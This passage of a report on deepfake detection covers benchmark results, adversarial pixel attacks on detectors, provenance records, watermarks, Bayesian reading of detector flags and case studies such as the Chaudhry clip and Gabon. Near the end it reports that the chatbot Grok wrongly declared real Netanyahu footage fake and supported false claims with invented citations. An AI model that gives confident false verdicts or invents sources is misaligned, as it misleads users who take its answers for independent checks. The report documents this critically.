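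False alarms matter just as much in politics. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector would flag 5% of the real clips in the general collection. At the same thresholds, the published detectors flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of the real political clips, and between 15.9% and 25.9% of those from the US State Department. An organisation that ran 1,000 real political clips through one of these detectors would therefore get 106 to 151 false alarms instead of the expected 50. A developer's stated false-alarm rate is of little use unless the developer measured it on footage similar to the clips being checked.

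### What the benchmarks measure

Detectors do well on standard collections and badly elsewhere, so the collections themselves may be part of the problem. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* by building the simplest detector they could. They took an existing encoder trained to represent ordinary video, left it unchanged, and added only a weighted sum of its features, like the one described above.

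The simple detector, which computes this sum, was trained on real videos and on fakes from a single generator, then tested on fakes from 31 generators in AIGVDBench, a standard collection. Its average AUC was 0.885, which beat eight of the top ten specialised detectors. The best of those had scored 0.898. On a collection of face swaps and animated faces, a similar program scored 0.797, compared with 0.830 for the best specialised detector.

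Pagon and colleagues conclude that high scores on such collections are weak evidence that a detector has learned anything specific to forgery. They also found that the simple detector did best on generators whose output resembled the fakes in its training data. Its AUC was 1.00 on some and 0.63 on the hardest. An average over many generators can therefore look impressive because many of the generators are alike.

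The result could also mean that a general encoder represents real flaws of synthesis, such as unnatural texture, because they make a picture look unlike ordinary footage. The simple detector might then be using a valid clue. But *CivicBench* suggests that much of the detectors' skill doesn't transfer to political clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained their detectors on part of AIGVDBench, and one that used compression data scored 0.985 on that collection but 0.714 on political clips. A simple detector based on CLIP fell from 0.956 to 0.781.

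### Results for cloned and synthetic voices

Detectors have done better on sound than on video. The best commercial tool in Chandra and colleagues' test caught 84% of the fake recordings, and its other results imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the real ones. Human listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study did much worse on both counts, though they heard different recordings.

That comparison makes the software look more accurate than it is. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had an audible sign of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. A fake that most of the commercial tools missed was therefore likely to be left out of the test. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made their audio collection easier.

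Open-source audio detectors were close to useless before retraining. One of them, P3, flagged every recording, real or fake. After retraining, it caught 82% of the fakes with a false-alarm rate of 12%.

Even the retrained programs were 7.2% less accurate on languages other than English, 7.7% less accurate with background noise and 17.9% less accurate with background music. Music also raised the rate of missed fakes by 26.1%. Forgers often add music to political clips, which can help a cloned voice get past a detector.

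More recently, Pagon and colleagues trained a simple audio detector, based on XLS-R, on a standard collection of synthetic speech published in 2019. Its equal error rate on that collection was 4.8%, meaning that it missed 4.8% of the fakes when the threshold was set so that it also wrongly flagged 4.8% of the real recordings. The best single system in the original competition had a rate of 4.0%.

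They then tried the detector on English speech from 84 generators in a newer collection, and it recognised an average of 88.8% of the fakes. It caught every clip from several generators but only 52% from Microsoft's VibeVoice, 48% from Kyutai's system and 39% from Deepgram's, so a forger who chose one of those three could often escape detection.

The newer collection also contained no real speech, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate. Neither this study nor Chandra and colleagues' gives separate results for telephone calls, which many impersonators use to reach officials. High scores on clean recordings may not apply to phone calls.

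### Deliberate manipulation in both directions

So far the forgers have not tried to defeat the software. But whoever uploads a video can adjust any of its pixels to change a detector's score. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this by hiding fakes from detectors and by making detectors flag real footage.

The team measured changes in grey levels, the 256 steps of brightness that an ordinary video file can record for a pixel. A change of one level is the smallest possible, and even four levels are hard to see. The table compares the six published detectors with Tau-Anchor, which the team designed to resist such changes.

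| Largest change to any pixel | Fakes still flagged, published detectors | Fakes still flagged, Tau-Anchor | Altered real clips flagged, published detectors | Altered real clips flagged, Tau-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 0–5% | 73% | 35–100% | 12% |
| 2 grey levels | 0–4% | 67% | 49–100% | 14% |
| 4 grey levels | 0–4% | 59% | 57–100% | 22% |

In this part of the test, Tau-Anchor flagged 78% of the fakes and 8% of the real clips when they had not been altered to fool detectors. The smallest possible alteration hid almost every fake from the six published detectors and made four of them flag nearly all the real clips. Earlier detectors that other researchers had built to resist such alterations did better, but none flagged more than 29% of the fakes after a change of two grey levels.

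Whether a clip keeps its label after the picture is changed depends on how far its score is from the threshold and how far a change of a given size can move that score. Tiny changes move an ordinary detector's score a long way. Tau-Anchor's score moves less because it starts from an encoder already trained on manipulated images. Its training also moves the scores of fakes just above the threshold further from it.

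A detector that rarely mistakes real clips for fakes can still miss most fakes. One of the earlier detectors flagged only 10% of the altered real clips at four grey levels, about half Tau-Anchor's rate on the same clips, but it caught only 18% of the fakes even before anyone had altered them.

Attempts to hide a fake from detection software often survive uploading. After ordinary re-encoding, 74% of the attempts that had succeeded against one published detector still worked, as did 84% of those that had succeeded against Tau-Anchor. Shrinking the video to a height of 360 pixels made more of them fail.

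In most of these attacks, the researchers had complete knowledge of the detector, which a forger might not have. But keeping the detector's design secret offers only limited protection, because one of their methods needed only the detector's scores. These were laboratory attacks, and *CivicBench* doesn't show that anyone has used them in a real political deception.

Other researchers also need to confirm Tau-Anchor's lead, since the same team built both the detector and the test. On a separate set of real official statements and generated clips, its AUC fell from 0.941 to 0.715, though none of the published detectors exceeded 0.462. It is much harder to manipulate than the other detectors, but a determined forger could still keep it from flagging about four in ten fakes and make it flag about one in five real clips.

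The attack on real footage may be more troublesome for anyone judging a report. An opponent could circulate a slightly altered copy of a genuine recording, then cite the detector's result as evidence that the recording is fake. Checking the original file, or a copy from another source, would expose the trick.

### Whether detection has a limit in principle

If generators improved until their recordings had exactly the same statistical properties as real ones, no detector could tell the two apart, because any score would be as likely for a fake as for a real recording.

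The argument also sets a limit on the way to that point. Let *d* be the total variation distance between fake and real recordings. To find it, consider every possible set of recordings and compare the probability that a fake belongs to the set with the probability that a real recording does. The largest difference is *d*, which is 0 if the two kinds are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The recordings that a detector flags are one such set, so for any detector:

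true-positive rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *d*

The AUC therefore cannot exceed ½ + *d* − *d*²/2. If *d* were 0.1, no software could catch more than 15% of the fakes at a false-alarm rate of 5%, or achieve an AUC above 0.595.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish how small *d* is now or how quickly it will shrink. A detector's results do give a minimum for *d*, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Tau-Anchor caught 78% of the unaltered fakes in *CivicBench* with 5% false alarms, so *d* was at least 0.73 for that collection. Some of the difference between the real and fake clips may come from where the researchers got them rather than from synthesis.

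The failure of today's detectors does not show that detection is near its limit. When Liang and colleagues tested clips that a generator had made from text alone, one conventional detector had an AUC of 0.159. It was wrong so consistently that reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.841. The fakes therefore still differed measurably from the real clips, though perhaps only in something like resolution or frame rate.

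To reach the limit, generators would have to match real recordings in everything that software can measure, including the faint noise of a camera sensor. Developers have less reason to perfect details that viewers don't notice, although a forger who wants to beat detectors does have a reason. Developers can also make generated recordings easier to identify by adding a watermark, a hidden signal that software can recognise. This works only if the generator adds a watermark and the forger doesn't remove it.

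If a detector flags 15% of fakes and 5% of real clips, its result for a single video is weak evidence. The difference is much clearer across many videos from the same account. Out of 100 videos, the detector should flag about 15 if all are fake and about 5 if all are real, provided its errors are independent.

Finally, the argument assumes that the checker has only the recording. Even if a fake video of a president surrendering matched real footage in every measurable way, the checker could use recordings from other cameras to prove that the room was empty at the time.

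## Reaching a verdict on a single clip

Someone checking a suspicious clip can usually trace its history, check the speaker's official channels, and look for other footage of the same event. It makes sense to do this before running any software, because a match with older footage can settle whether the clip is genuine, whereas a detector's score only changes the probability that it is.

### Saving the clip and finding its source

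The checker should first save the earliest copy, because posts disappear and a video loses detail each time a platform re-encodes it. This means finding the first upload, downloading the best version available and archiving the page with its caption, account name and time. Later copies may lack a satirical caption, or someone may have cropped out a generator's logo. If the person who filmed or first received the clip will help, the checker should ask for the original file, because many messaging apps compress files sent through them.

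The checker then looks for the footage that a forger might have started from, by taking several still frames and running each through a reverse image search, which finds similar pictures online. Lip-syncing mostly changes the mouth and a face swap mostly changes the face, so the rest of the frame often leads to the original. The match has to include details that vary from day to day. A spokesman may stand at the same lectern every week, but the same reporters are unlikely to sit in the same order wearing the same clothes.

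The same search can expose miscaptioned footage, but it can't show that a clip is genuine. A fully generated video has no source footage to find, and a cloned voice on a phone call has no image to search for.

### Checking the speaker, the place and the time

If a public figure appears to announce something, the checker looks for it on that person's own channels, in broadcasters' full recordings and in footage from other cameras. Finding nothing is strong evidence against a televised speech, but hardly any evidence against a supposedly leaked phone call. A denial is weak evidence by itself, because a politician might also deny a genuine recording.

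The checker compares buildings, signs and hills with maps and satellite pictures to check where the clip was filmed. Shadows, weather and references to recent events help establish when. If these details contradict the caption, the caption is wrong, even if the recording is genuine. A match supports the caption, but parts of the clip may still be fake, since a forger can insert a figure into real footage of the right place.

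### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under this standard, a camera, editing program or AI generator lists facts about the file, such as the tool that made it and any later edits. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the list and the hash with a secret key.

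To check the record, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. If even one pixel has changed since the signing, the two hashes will differ. The software then checks the signature against a certificate that identifies the key's owner and looks for that certificate on a list of trusted ones.

A valid record proves that the owner of the key signed those statements and that nobody has altered the file since. It doesn't prove that the scene is real, because somebody could point a C2PA camera at a screen showing a deepfake and still get a valid record. A record that mentions an AI tool doesn't prove that the event is invented either, because the photographer may have used the tool only to tidy the background. The checker therefore has to read the list of edits as well as the name of the tool.

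Records are also easy to lose. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026), a paper on tracing misused AI images, notes that users can strip them and platforms may drop them when re-encoding an upload. A forger who runs an open-source generator on their own computer may never create a record.

### Watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermarking system. After a generator finishes an image, an encoder adds a pattern too faint for people to notice. A matching decoder later looks for the pattern and gives a score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a positive result. By the time of the paper, Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames this way.

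The decoder looks for a watermark that the developers added on purpose, so it can have far fewer false alarms than software that looks for accidental flaws. Gowal and colleagues compared their system with others at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, after compressing, distorting and otherwise altering the images. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that a participating generator made or altered at least part of the picture, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers accept that perfect security is impossible, and one of the attacks they consider is forging a watermark, which could make a real photograph look AI-made.

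*COVER* (2026), which proposes a watermark for video, reports that developers had mostly trained and tested earlier video watermarks against distortions borrowed from work on still images. Video compression works differently, so a watermark that survives in a photograph may not survive in a clip.

### How often marks survive on platforms

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested what happens to machine-readable marks on social media. In September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files contained these marks. The researchers uploaded them to four platforms and waited 24 hours to see whether each platform would add an AI label.

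| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| All | 36 of 59 (61%) |

They then downloaded the posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original marks, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still read their own companies' marks. Those tools are therefore worth trying, along with looking for a C2PA record, when only a downloaded copy is available. TikTok consistently attached its own AI labels to the downloaded files, so a record found in a TikTok video may come from the platform rather than the generator.

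Labelling of AI-made posts seems to be improving. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found correct labels on only 169 of 516 such posts (33%). In March 2026, it found rates ranging from 14% on Instagram (15 of 105 images) to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest. The tests used different mixtures of platforms and generators, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

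In all of these tests the researchers, unlike a forger, wanted the platforms to find the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the same four platforms for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and identified 43 deepfakes in a sample of 400 posts. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. The true labelled share may be lower, because the researchers counted only fakes they could recognise. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a clip is real.

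### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide new AI generators to mark what those systems produce. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gave companies until 2 December 2026 to make older systems comply.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company must put machine-readable marks in its output and give people a way to detect them. If a video has sound, the company must mark both the sound and the picture. The rule covers cloning a particular person's voice but not minor edits such as cropping or removing noise. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

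A voluntary code of practice gives the technical detail. CEPIC, a picture-industry association, reports that the code calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Companies that sign the code must also ban their users from deliberately stripping the metadata, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media.

EBU (2026), a bulletin from the European Broadcasting Union, overstates the Act's scope by saying it requires labels on all AI-generated or modified content. Only people and organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes, so somebody who posts one in a purely personal capacity is exempt. The Act does not require platforms that only pass on other people's content to preserve marks, although the Commission encourages them to. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover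 some of the forgers most relevant to this report.

Early compliance was patchy when Indicator tested generator companies in August 2026. Seven appeared to have no public detection tool, and only one of the existing tools recognised every image made by its own company's generator. Some of those companies may still have been within the December deadline. The law should gradually make positive results more common, but a missing mark will prove little as long as forgers can use a generator that doesn't add one.

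### Running detectors

The checker should run detectors after these checks, testing the sound and the picture separately because a combined score can hide a fake voice laid over real pictures. It also helps to test a long clip in sections, in case the forger changed only a few sentences.

A detector's score of "99% AI-generated" is a position on the program's own scale, not a 99% chance that the clip is fake. Its meaning depends on how often fakes and real recordings of the same kind score that high. One way to find out is to run genuine recordings of the same speaker, from the same channel and at the same quality, through the same tool. If several of those also score 99%, the suspicious clip's score is almost no evidence that it is fake.

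The checker should also choose the tools in advance and report every result. Suppose five tools each wrongly flag 10% of real clips, and their errors are unrelated. Then 41% of real clips will get a false flag from at least one tool, so someone who keeps trying tools until one gives the desired answer will often get it.

### What a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged clip is fake depends on how common fakes are among the clips checked. Suppose a detector flags 80% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips, and a newsroom uses it on 1,000 clips.

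| | 2% of clips are fake | 50% of clips are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes among the 1,000 clips | 20 | 500 |
| Fakes correctly flagged | 16 | 400 |
| Real clips wrongly flagged | 98 | 50 |
| Chance that a flagged clip is fake | 14% | 89% |
| Chance that an unflagged clip is fake | 0.5% | 18% |

When fakes are rare, most flags are wrong because there are so many real clips to flag by mistake. When half the clips are fake, a flag is usually right, but nearly one in five clips that pass is fake.

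The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the number of fakes with the number of real clips. If 20 clips are fake and 980 are real, the odds are 1 to 49. The rule for updating them is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting a result if the clip is fake, divided by the chance of getting it if the clip is real. For a flag from this detector, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. A flag raises the odds that the clip is fake from 1:49 to 8:49, which is a probability of 8/57, or 14%. If half the clips are fake, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 8:1, or 89%. For an unflagged clip, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22, which lowers odds of 1:1 to 2:9, or 18%.

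Likelihood ratios vary widely among real tools. The best commercial audio tool in Chandra and colleagues' test had a ratio of about 12, while Gemini's verdicts on crisis footage had a ratio of about 2.

The checker should base the starting odds on how common fakes are among clips that arrive in the same way as this one. The right-hand column is a reasonable guide for a fact-checker's tip line, since fakes were about that common among the suspicious videos that Chandra and colleagues collected. The left-hand column may be closer for a newsroom that scans everything posted about a war. A checker who doesn't know the base rate can try both columns. If the verdict changes from "probably real" to "probably fake" between them, the detector's result isn't enough to decide whether the clip is real.

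### Why a second detector adds less than it seems to

When a second detector also flags the clip, multiplying the odds by 8 again is valid only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two flags would then raise the odds from 1:49 to 64:49, a probability of 57%. But detectors trained on similar data, or built on the same encoder, tend to fail on the same clips. Heavy compression or an odd frame rate that confuses one will probably confuse the other.

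Suppose the second detector flags 95% of the fakes that the first one flagged, but also 70% of the real clips that the first one flagged. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, and raises the chance that a clip is fake from 14% to only 18%.

Detectors can also miss the same fakes. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, which the White House posted. Most of the detectors labeled it real. Most also missed alterations in the newspaper's own tests, so several "real" verdicts on a partly altered picture may all repeat the same mistake.

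A second check is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the first, as a watermark check would. Suppose 30% of the fakes that a newsroom receives still carry a readable watermark, and the decoder wrongly finds one in 0.1% of real clips. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 300, enough to raise the chance that a clip is fake from 2% to 86%. A negative result has a ratio of about 0.7, which lowers a 50% chance only to 41%.

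### The Chaudhry clip

On 7 May 2025 India launched Operation Sindoor, a series of air strikes on Pakistan, after gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day a video of Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, spread on X, Facebook and WhatsApp. In it he appeared to tell reporters, in a mix of English and Urdu, that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighter jets.

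Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, noticed that the lips didn't always match the words. It ran frames from the clip through a reverse image search and found a Facebook broadcast of a press conference that Chaudhry had given on 27 December 2024. The same footage was on the YouTube channel of his office, Inter-Services Public Relations (ISPR). The journalists shown taking notes 39 seconds into the fake sit in the same order and wear the same clothes in the December recording. Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, published by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM on 9 May, also traced the footage to that day.

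The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune gave a different origin for the clip in *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025). It thought the forger had spliced false material into footage of Chaudhry's real news conference on 8 May, and cited a jump in the sound and a shot of the crowd that hid the join. Those signs of editing don't show when the footage was filmed, so the matching frames, which point to December, are better evidence of its origin.

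Checking the speaker's channels has to include checking the words. Chaudhry did speak to the press on 8 May, so anyone who confirmed only that would have been falsely reassured. He announced that Pakistan had shot down 25 Indian drones. Soch Fact Check (2025), a Pakistani organisation, went through the footage of all his press conferences since the Pahalgam attack and found no admission that Pakistan had lost two jets. It found none in official statements or credible news reports either. Such an admission in the middle of a conflict would have been major news around the world, so its absence was strong evidence against the clip.

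None of these four reports mentions a provenance record or a watermark. The three fact-checking organisations used detectors, mostly on the audio. Alt News used Hive Moderation, which scored the audio 99% AI-generated and the visuals 3%. Soch Fact Check's tool rated the audio fake, and BOOM's found a 2% match with a live human voice. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told BOOM that his team's models also flagged the voice.

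Someone who had tested only the picture might have judged the clip genuine. The low visual score was partly right, since most of each frame was real. But Farid found that the mouth movements didn't match the sound, which suggested that the forger had altered the mouth to fit the new voice. Hive's visual detector had apparently missed this. The detector had done poorly at catching fakes in Lin and colleagues' test, so its score of 3% was not strong evidence that the picture was unaltered.

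This calculation starts from the cautious assumption that only 2% of such clips are fake. The four audio results may share errors, so they are counted as one, with the likelihood ratio of 12 from the best commercial tool. That raises the chance of a fake to only 20%. The footage match is much stronger evidence. If checkers find the source of half of all fakes like this one, and a genuine new recording would match an old one this closely once in 10,000 times, the likelihood ratio is 5,000, and the match alone raises the chance from 2% to 99%. The half and the one in 10,000 are guesses, but even if they make the ratio ten times too high, the chance is still 91%.

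The match shows that the clip is false, but not that AI made it, because a human impersonator could have dubbed the old footage. The audio results and Farid's finding about the mouth are the most important evidence on whether AI was used, and they make "deepfake" a much better description than "cheapfake".

The verdict also leaves open whether Pakistan had lost any jets, since it only removes one apparent piece of evidence for the losses. Chatterjee noted that there were unverified reports of two losses and no official confirmation.

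Several news outlets had already reported the admission as fact. News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip and later took its video down. The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published articles and then removed them, and The Times of India rewrote the headline and text of its story. Alt News showed this using archived copies and the web address of The Times of India's article, which still contained the old headline. On 8 May, a reader looking for confirmation could have found the admission reported in three newspapers, but these reports were not independent evidence because they all relied on the same clip. Results from detectors trained on the same data have a similar problem.

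## Real recordings dismissed as fake

Newspapers mistook the fake Chaudhry clip for a genuine recording. People also mistake genuine recordings for fakes, and someone with something to hide can encourage them to. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) called the benefit to that person the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*.

Chesney and Citron described two ways in which deepfakes could help a person escape a true accusation. One is to produce a fake that contradicts the accusation, which is risky because somebody may expose it. The other is to call a genuine recording a deepfake, which requires no forgery. They expected the second tactic to work better as the public learned more about deepfakes, since warnings that make people doubt fakes can also make them doubt real recordings. They also expected people to use the existence of deepfakes as an excuse for rejecting unwelcome evidence.

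Discussions of the liar's dividend often fail to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. A minister who knows that a recording of himself taking a bribe is genuine but calls it AI-generated is lying, while a viewer who sincerely concludes that real footage is fake is mistaken. Either can happen without the other, because the minister may convince nobody, and viewers may doubt a recording that nobody has lied about. To show that someone benefited from such a lie, we need evidence that the recording was genuine, that the person knew it, and that the denial helped. When the public sincerely doubts a real recording, the person shown in it may gain nothing, or may even be harmed.

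### Experiments on false denials

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether such lies work. The five survey experiments ran between February 2021 and November 2022 and included 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four politicians no longer in office, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the incident and others read a transcript.

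Participants, except for a comparison group, next read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. One version claimed that the story was false and played on how hard it is to know what is true. Another also called the story false, but blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. All the participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

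The table shows how much that score rose, compared with no response, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary.

| Experiment and type of denial | Read about the incident | Watched it on video |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021, appeal to uncertainty | 0.19 | No clear effect |
| February 2021, attack on opponents | 0.15 | No clear effect |
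| November 2022, appeal to uncertainty | 0.24 | No clear effect |
| November 2022, attack on opponents | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Across all four experiments that compared denial with silence, politicians who denied a written report gained an average of 0.17 by appealing to uncertainty and 0.21 by attacking opponents, which is fairly large for one short statement. In the first experiment, 44% of readers who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a denial. Even people from the other party became somewhat more favourable.

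The denials failed against video in three of four tests. The exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Awareness of deepfakes was also higher by then, with 8% of participants not having heard of them, compared with 22% in the first experiment. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered, or whether the two samples simply differed. Politicians denying a video also had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, while those denying a text report only had to say that the story was untrue. Alleging a deepfake is a bigger claim, which may explain some of the gap between text and video.

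It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on mentioning misinformation. In a separate text-only experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial. The appeal outperformed the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. A plain denial, which politicians used long before deepfakes, may therefore bring most of the same gain.

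The denials did not always work by changing what people believed. Only the last experiment, which asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, found that denials clearly lowered belief, from 44% when the politician stayed silent to about 35%. Denials did not lower trust in the media compared with silence in any of the experiments.

### Later experiments

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that calling a real video a deepfake can help a politician. They showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's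 leadership ability 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

The apology makes this result hard to interpret. A politician who apologises for the incident has admitted to it, so the gap combines any benefit of lying with the damage done by confessing. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from people believing the video was fake. The participants also knew little about either politician beforehand and had no stake in their careers. Schiff and colleagues' participants were somewhat familiar with half of the videos they saw, which may have made those videos harder to deny.

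The German experiment took place in early 2024, so both studies of denials were done before anybody could generate a convincing video from a written description. More recent work measures how much people doubt real footage when nobody has denied it. Sarfraz and colleagues suggest that viewers in their test doubted real footage because they knew AI footage might be present. Groh and colleagues found much less doubt when they did not mention fakes, but that experiment is several years old, and doubt may well be more common now.

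### Denials outside the laboratory

Calling a real recording fake can fail, as it did in Sudan. In July 2023, after a recording of one of his conversations leaked, the politician Mubarak Ardol said his opponents had made it with AI. Later investigation indicated that it was genuine. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% distrusted his statement and 1.9% trusted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce the recording's overlapping voices, private jokes and local slang. Others said they already knew what kind of man Ardol was.

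By comparison, 9.4% of 106 comments expressed trust in a post containing a fake recording of Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, Sudan's army chief. That gap is weak evidence that fakes deceive more people than false denials do, because the most-liked comments on a post don't represent the public, and Mohamed classified comments by whether they expressed trust or distrust in the whole post, including the caption.

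The best-known American example is harder to classify. In September 2025 a video circulated of items being thrown from a White House window. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite an Associated Press report that President Trump called it AI after his team had indicated that it was real. The team had little reason to vouch for a fake, so its account is some evidence that the video was genuine. But the contradiction doesn't establish that Trump lied, because he may have believed the video was fake. Showing that he gained a liar's dividend would also require evidence that people believed him or that he avoided some criticism as a result.

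Early in Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army spread a claim that Hemedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that AI had produced all later footage of him. In a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, 378 people said they had seen a video of him after the reports of his death. Just over half believed it was real, and 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Not all the doubters suspected AI, since some rumours involved a double or a twin. Mohamed suggests that many people wanted him to be dead, either as a punishment or because his death might end the war.

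### Gabon's New Year video

The most widely cited case of a real video causing harm because people thought it was fake began with rumours about Gabon's missing president, Ali Bongo. He had a stroke in October 2018 and stayed abroad for treatment. His government released a few pictures and a silent video, and did not announce the stroke until December. On 31 December it broadcast a New Year address in which Bongo looked stiff and spoke strangely. A week later, on 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station and attempted a coup.

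Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reported that Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against Bongo, thought the address was a deepfake. He said the face seemed immobile and the eyes moved out of step with the jaw. Other critics noticed that Bongo blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Infrequent blinking was a known flaw of early face swaps, but Bongo's illness could also have caused all these signs. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who distrusted the government's account of Bongo's health, thought that the man in the video was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the differences.

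Hany Farid, the forensics expert who later examined the Chaudhry clip, told Mother Jones that something in the video didn't look right, while Deeptrace Labs, a detection company, did not believe it was a deepfake. Neither would give a definite verdict. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, a later summary, states that forensic analysis never showed that the video was a deepfake and that make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery most likely explain Bongo's appearance. Bongo later returned to Gabon, as The Global Observatory noted, so the theory that the government was hiding his death was wrong.

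The soldiers' own statement is the best evidence of what they objected to. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had "reinforced doubts" about whether Bongo could do his job, according to TimesLIVE's *Gabon soldiers seize state radio in apparent coup attempt* (2019). City A.M.'s *Soldiers seize radio station in oil-rich Gabon in coup attempt* (2019) reports that the plotters called it a "pitiful sight". These complaints make sense only if the man on screen was Bongo and he was visibly ill, and the passages the two outlets quoted don't mention a fake.

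Schiff and colleagues nevertheless introduce the case as one in which an allegation of a deepfake "helped to spur" a coup. The soldiers' words support only the narrower claim that the video gave them a justification, because it made the president look unfit. They might have attempted the coup even without the video. The attempt collapsed within hours, and the presidency announced that its forces had arrested Obiang and killed two of his soldiers, according to the German broadcaster DW.

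### Netanyahu's six fingers

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, many people online believed that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. The rumour was already spreading when he gave a press conference on 12 March, although it is usually traced to how his hand looked in the footage. People had already claimed that a strike had hit his family and noted his absence from a meeting, and on 11 March somebody had posted an apparently AI-made video of a man resembling him lying on rubble. Tuquero (2026) set out this sequence in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

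A still image from the press conference then seemed to show six fingers on Netanyahu's right hand. Tuquero explained the next day, in *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, that light on the edge of his palm had probably made it look like an extra finger. The full recording showed five fingers on each hand, and showed Netanyahu answering reporters by video link. Several news organisations had also covered the event.

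On 13 March Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, wrongly told users that the hand "clearly shows six fingers" and called this a classic sign of AI. It added that it could find no original video from mainstream outlets, although the Israeli government had put the whole press conference on YouTube. Grok had in effect repeated the rumour's argument about the same still image, but people may have taken its answer for an independent check. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) quotes Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, as warning that machine verification feels more objective than human judgment and can create false confidence. Gregory also said that Grok had supported false claims about footage from Iran with invented citations to well-known news organisations.

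On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Viewers objected that his coffee should have spilled, that his pocket seemed to jump, and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok called this video a deepfake too. The next day he posted another, filmed outdoors, and people pointed to a ring that vanished in some frames, probably because of compression. Users labelled that video fake in X's Community Notes, which are meant to correct misleading posts. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates online media, told Chowdhury that when someone disproved one piece of "evidence", believers moved on to the next without reconsidering.

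Software and experts did not all agree about the café video:

| Who or what examined it | Result |
|---|---|
| Three expert teams contacted through WITNESS | Very likely authentic |
| GetReal Security, a company that Farid co-founded | No sign of AI in the sound or picture |
| Two researchers at Northwestern University | Mixed results across the videos they analysed |
| One online detector | "96.9 percent AI-generated" |

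Chopra (2026) reports the last result in *What's real anymore?*, written for the news agency AFP, and adds that other tools reached the opposite conclusion. The WITNESS teams also saw some tools flag odd pixels around the coffee cup, and attributed them to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. A false alarm can occur without anyone tampering with the video, although a hostile user could also tamper with it to cause one.

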